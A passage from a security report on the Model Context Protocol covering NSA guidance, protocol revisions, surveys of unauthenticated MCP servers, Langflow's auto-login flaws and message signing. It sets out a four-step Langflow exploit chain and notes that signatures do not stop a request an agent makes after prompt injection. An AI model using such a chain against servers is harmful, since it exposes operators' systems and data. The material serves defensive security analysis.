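| Log and detect | Record each call's parameters and the identities involved, and connect the logs to security monitoring | Auditability |
| Track and patch flaws | Keep an inventory of servers, versions and known problems | All five, indirectly |
| Scan the network | Look for servers without authentication or approval | Authentication |

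Authentication gets the least practical help. The NSA lists missing logins and unmanaged tokens among the main problems, but none of the nine groups explains how to log users in or give each one a narrowly scoped token. An operator who scans the network and finds an open server has to look elsewhere for how to secure it.

Scanning also misses local servers that use the stdio transport, because they don't listen on the network. To find them, an organisation has to read its hosts' configuration files. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, recommends recording each server's name, transport, version and address or start command from these files. For remote servers, Trent suggests requesting the tool list without credentials and investigating any server that returns it.

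### What has changed since May

Some of the NSA's criticisms no longer describe the current protocol:

| NSA's point in May 2026 | Position after the July 2026 revision |
|---|---|
| MCP doesn't tie a session to an identity | MCP no longer has sessions, so servers have to check the caller on every request |
| Client and server can't exchange role permissions when they connect | The opening handshake is gone, and a token's scopes accompany each request |
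| Servers can query their clients and sometimes act through them | Servers ask for input when they answer a call, and MCP has deprecated Sampling, which let them use the client's model |
| MCP gives only basic guidance on logging | MCP has deprecated its Logging feature and standardised trace identifiers, but still leaves audit records to deployers |
| Authorization is optional | Unchanged |
| Message integrity depends on the encrypted connection | Unchanged |

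The first change makes server developers responsible for binding each state handle to its owner. Older servers still have sessions, so the NSA's warning about stolen session identifiers applies to them.

The NSA also says that the core specification doesn't require token lifetimes to be managed. This is too broad, because the current rules require refresh-token rotation for desktop programs and similar clients, though they only recommend short lifetimes for access tokens.

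### Other official and industry guidance

For agents in general, the NSA refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the international guidance that Australia's cyber security centre published in April 2026. An organisation deciding whether to use agents would start with that document, while the NSA's sheet is more useful to a team that has already chosen MCP.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents, the subject that the NSA's recommendations cover least. The centre requested comments on how organisations could apply existing identity standards, so the paper was a step towards guidance rather than a set of instructions.

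According to the NSA, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, raises closely related concerns about scope control, trust boundaries and the misuse of agents in MCP systems. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications and a separate standard for testing ordinary web applications. The NSA recommends the testing standard's session rules as a model for protecting MCP messages. Those rules are specific enough for a developer to test, unlike much of the NSA's own advice.

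### How many servers lack authentication

The most informative survey of actual practice is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, published by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues in May 2026. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index devices on the internet, and sent each one an MCP handshake. This left 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found that 99 were MCP servers.

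Other surveys used different methods. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports a scan from April 2026 that listed each server's tools but did not run them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven sources in July and tested servers for flaws. The security companies TrendAI and Knostic ran smaller scans.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or keys, 30.45% used OAuth |
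| Censys | 12,520 exposed services | 11,379 listed at least one tool, and 687 appeared to offer control of the system |
| Padilla | 414 tested, of 640 confirmed | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| TrendAI | 1,467 exposed servers | 1,227 used an outdated transport |
| Knostic | 119 checked by hand, of 1,862 found | All 119 listed their tools without authentication |

All these surveys cover only servers that outsiders can reach over the internet. They miss servers on company networks, which may be better protected, or may have no authentication because their operators trust the network. Search engines also find servers through the information those servers reveal, so open servers may be easier to find. This could help explain why Knostic's share is so much higher than that of Zhou and colleagues.

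Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant to keep it internal but had left out authentication.

Censys found about 90 servers with tools named `run_command`, `execute_command` or similar. It also found one server that displayed what looked like a company's production settings and API keys, but this was probably a honeypot, a decoy that records attackers' behaviour. Censys didn't call any tools, so its figures show what servers advertised but not what a stranger could have done with them.

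Padilla's 91.8 percent is the share of servers without OAuth, which includes any that authenticate callers another way, such as with an API key. By the same measure, the figure from Zhou and colleagues would be 69.55 percent. Padilla also tested as an attacker without an account, which may have tilted the sample towards open servers, because those that reject such callers are harder to test.

Padilla's count of 687 tools that can run system commands without access controls also needs confirmation. Censys found the same number of system-control services in an earlier and much larger sample. The two figures measure different things, so they are unlikely to match by chance.

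Padilla's tests found 68 reportable flaws, including database injection and server-side request forgery. Of 464 servers confirmed in one run, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without security review, but a server may also disappear because its owner ended a demonstration or fixed a mistake.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

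Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Problems with dynamic client registration affected 96.6 percent of the servers, and weaknesses in PKCE or the consent page affected 85.7 percent.

These 119 servers are not typical of all OAuth servers. The researchers needed to register clients automatically, so they started with the 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration. They then excluded duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers with strict company access controls. Excluding those 316 probably removed many of the better-protected servers.

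The choice of servers also affects the most striking result, which concerns registration services that accept any redirect address from an anonymous caller. Every server in the sample had open registration, which makes this mistake easy. MCP deprecated open registration two months later, so the result supports that decision more than it describes servers that register clients in other ways.

### Where the 8.5 percent figure comes from

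Articles about MCP security often repeat that only 8.5 percent of servers use OAuth. The figure comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which the security company Astrix published on 15 October. It measures something different from the surveys above.

Skverer's team downloaded the README files, the introductory documentation, of 5,205 software projects on GitHub. A language model read each file and decided whether the project was a real MCP server and which credentials it used. About 30 percent of the projects weren't real servers, so the headline's 5,200 servers were closer to 3,600. The results were:

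| Credential mentioned in the README | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| API key or access token | About 53% |
| OAuth | About 8.5% |
| Credentials of an unknown type | 26.4% |

The remaining 12 percent or so mentioned no credentials. OAuth therefore accounted for about 14 percent of the servers whose credential type the model could identify. Skverer acknowledges that the large "unknown" group suggests the model had difficulty classifying credentials.

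More importantly, the study examined the credentials a server uses to reach another service, such as GitHub or a database, not whether users have to log in to the MCP server. A local server that reads a GitHub key from its environment counts as using a static key, even though no stranger can connect to it. The 8.5 percent and the 30.45 percent that Zhou and colleagues report can therefore both be right.

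Skverer's figures still support a narrower concern about long-lived keys. Of the servers that used API keys, 79 percent read them from environment variables, which protect keys poorly. Astrix sells products that manage such credentials and released a free tool with the study, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

### Langflow: an insecure default and its repairs

Langflow, an open-source tool for building agent workflows, can offer those workflows to other programs as MCP tools. Its automatic login setting, on by default, logged every visitor in as a superuser with full administrative rights. The code included a warning that developers should use it only during development.

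IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed the consequences in two bulletins on 2 July 2026. The first, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), says that the login service gave a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to anyone who could reach the server over the network. Loose browser settings could also have let any website a user visited steal a token. The second bulletin (IBM, 2026) showed how an attacker could combine the token with a code-checking function to run programs on the server. Version 1.10.1 was meant to fix both flaws.

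In August, IBM's *Security Bulletin* described a related fault in Langflow's MCP code. Each project's authentication setting defaulted to "none", and if an operator had enabled a component called MCP Composer, Langflow treated callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM said an earlier fix had been incomplete.

On 28 October, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws in Langflow. Both affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, required no account to exploit and scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). CVE-2026-93680 let attackers bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186, which IBM linked to the listing of MCP tools, let them run code.

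Trent explains how the two could work together:

1. The attacker contacts the automatic login service and receives a superuser session.
2. The attacker uses the session to list Langflow's MCP tools, which include tools for editing and running workflows.
3. The attacker adds a component containing Python code to a workflow.
4. Langflow runs the code with the rights of its own process.

According to Trent, earlier fixes had shortened the token's lifetime but still let anyone obtain one without logging in. The shorter lifetime gave little protection because an attacker could request a new token at any time.

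IBM described one of the October flaws as an incomplete repair of an automatic login control but did not publicly link it to the July fix. It didn't say whether servers with automatic login switched off were vulnerable. A public module for the testing toolkit Metasploit can list a server's tools through the authentication flaw but doesn't run code, and its author had tested it only with automatic login on. By the end of October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added either October flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, although it had added the July code-execution flaw in August.

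Version 1.13.0 fixes both flaws and turns automatic login off by default. The Hacker News reports that IBM offered no workaround for operators who couldn't upgrade. Operators who relied on automatic login had to prepare their existing account for password login before upgrading, or risk locking themselves out. Reinstalling the program to regain access could permanently delete their workflows. They wouldn't have needed this migration if automatic login had been off by default from the first release.

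Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports a similar August flaw in Langflow's A2A service that let outsiders run code if an operator had enabled A2A and published a workflow without authentication. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the number of exposed Langflow installations detected by Censys grew 169 percent over nine months.

An organisation could have protected Langflow from anonymous callers by putting a login gateway in front of it and closing every other route to it, even while Langflow's own fixes were incomplete.

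### What signed messages would add

The NSA wants MCP developers to sign sensitive messages. MCP relies on TLS, which encrypts the connection between two programs. If a gateway decrypts a request to inspect it, the server can't use TLS to tell whether the gateway changed anything, but it can tell by checking a signature made by the client.

MCP has no standard signature field, but two companies could agree on one. For the `pay_invoice` call in the earlier example, the client might add this to the request:

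```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example/signature": {
    "key_id": "desk-assistant-17",
    "request_id": "b91f6c20",
    "expires": "2026-12-03T10:06:11Z",
    "value": "[signature over the whole request except this value]"
  }
}
```

The payment server checks the signature with the client's public key, rejects the request if it has expired, and stores `request_id` so that it can recognise a copy. Suppose someone copies the request and its access token from the gateway and tries to make the company pay twice:

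| Request to the payment server | Result |
|---|---|
| The original at 10:05:41 | Accepted |
| A copy at 10:05:50 | Rejected, because the server has seen its `request_id` |
| A copy at 10:20:00 | Rejected, because it has expired |
| A version with a different invoice number | Rejected, because the signature doesn't match |
| A new request that the agent makes after a prompt injection | Accepted, because the client signs it |

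The last row shows the main limit of a signature, which proves that a message came from the holder of the key and hasn't been changed, but not that the employee wanted the payment.

Signing also has drawbacks. A server that runs as several copies needs a shared store of recent identifiers, or an attacker could send a duplicate message to another copy of the server. The shared store takes away some of the scaling benefit of the July revision. Both sides also have to convert the JSON text to the same form before signing it, as they do with A2A's Agent Cards. Signing is therefore easier to justify for payments than for weather forecasts.

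### Who should enforce security

Hou and colleagues want to build much more of the security into the protocol. They argue that existing defences mostly protect one agent or stop one type of attack, while the underlying problems are fragmented authentication, the lack of shared trust and poor audit records. Besides the delegation and audit references described earlier, their proposed extension, Secure MCP (SMCP), would have a registry of verified participants, including users, agents, tools and servers, and would require both sides of a connection to prove their identity.

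The strongest argument for this approach is that some controls work only if everyone uses the same format. A2A, for example, has no standard field for the delegation chain. The surveys also show that many developers leave out optional protections. If the specification required every remote server to authenticate its callers, customers and test tools could at least identify the servers that broke the rule.

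The opposing view starts from the MCP maintainers' concession that the protocol can't enforce its own security principles. A protocol can require a host to ask for consent, but it can't ensure that the host displays the request clearly or that the user reads it. It also can't verify that a tool does what its description says. Only the host controls what the user sees, and only whoever runs the server can put it in a sandbox.

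There are also practical reasons to leave these controls to hosts, servers and gateways. A local calculator and a payment server need different protection. An organisation can add a gateway to old servers immediately, whereas a new protocol rule helps only after developers update their software. The results for OAuth servers also show that detailed rules don't guarantee correct software. Some of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues tested for, such as accepting a login without PKCE, break rules already in OAuth 2.1.

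The Langflow case partly supports both sides. If the protocol had required servers to authenticate callers, Langflow's "none" setting would have clearly breached it. But automatic login issued valid superuser sessions, so a server that checked only that a session was valid would have accepted them. Secure MCP's registry might have kept out an unknown client if Langflow's developers had implemented the check and left it on by default. The registry would also be a new target, because whoever controlled it could admit a hostile server.

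The two sides disagree more about identity than about consent and tool safety. Even with Hou and colleagues' extension, a host would still need to show the user a request and a server would need to apply the access rules. The case for a common standard is strongest for information that passes between organisations, such as who started a task and which agent is acting, and the case for local control is strongest for decisions that depend on the user, the data or the machine.

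### Security added after deployment

The surveys offer some evidence that optional security reaches existing software slowly. MCP gained authorization rules in March 2025, but more than a year later, two in five servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample had no authentication. TrendAI found that 84 percent of the exposed servers it counted still used the transport that the same revision replaced.

Censys found protocol versions later than March 2025 on fewer than 2 percent of the services it scanned, but this figure may understate support for later versions. In the old handshake, a server replied with the version the client requested if it supported that version, so the result may partly reflect what Censys's scanner requested.

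Early official sample servers may be one reason for the delay. Skverer says almost all the first ones used broad, long-lived credentials such as GitHub access tokens. The maintainers later corrected the samples, but by then thousands of developers had copied the pattern. This explanation is plausible, although the study didn't trace individual servers back to the samples.

None of the surveys followed the same servers from before a security change to long after it, so they can't show how many operators added authentication late, how much it cost them, or whether servers with security built in from the start had fewer breaches. A low rate of OAuth use could come from old servers that nobody updated or from new ones whose developers ignored the rules.

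The time a late change takes also depends on the control. An operator can put a login page in front of an open demonstration server in an afternoon, but rebuilding the permissions behind a shared database account, like the invoice server's, takes much longer.
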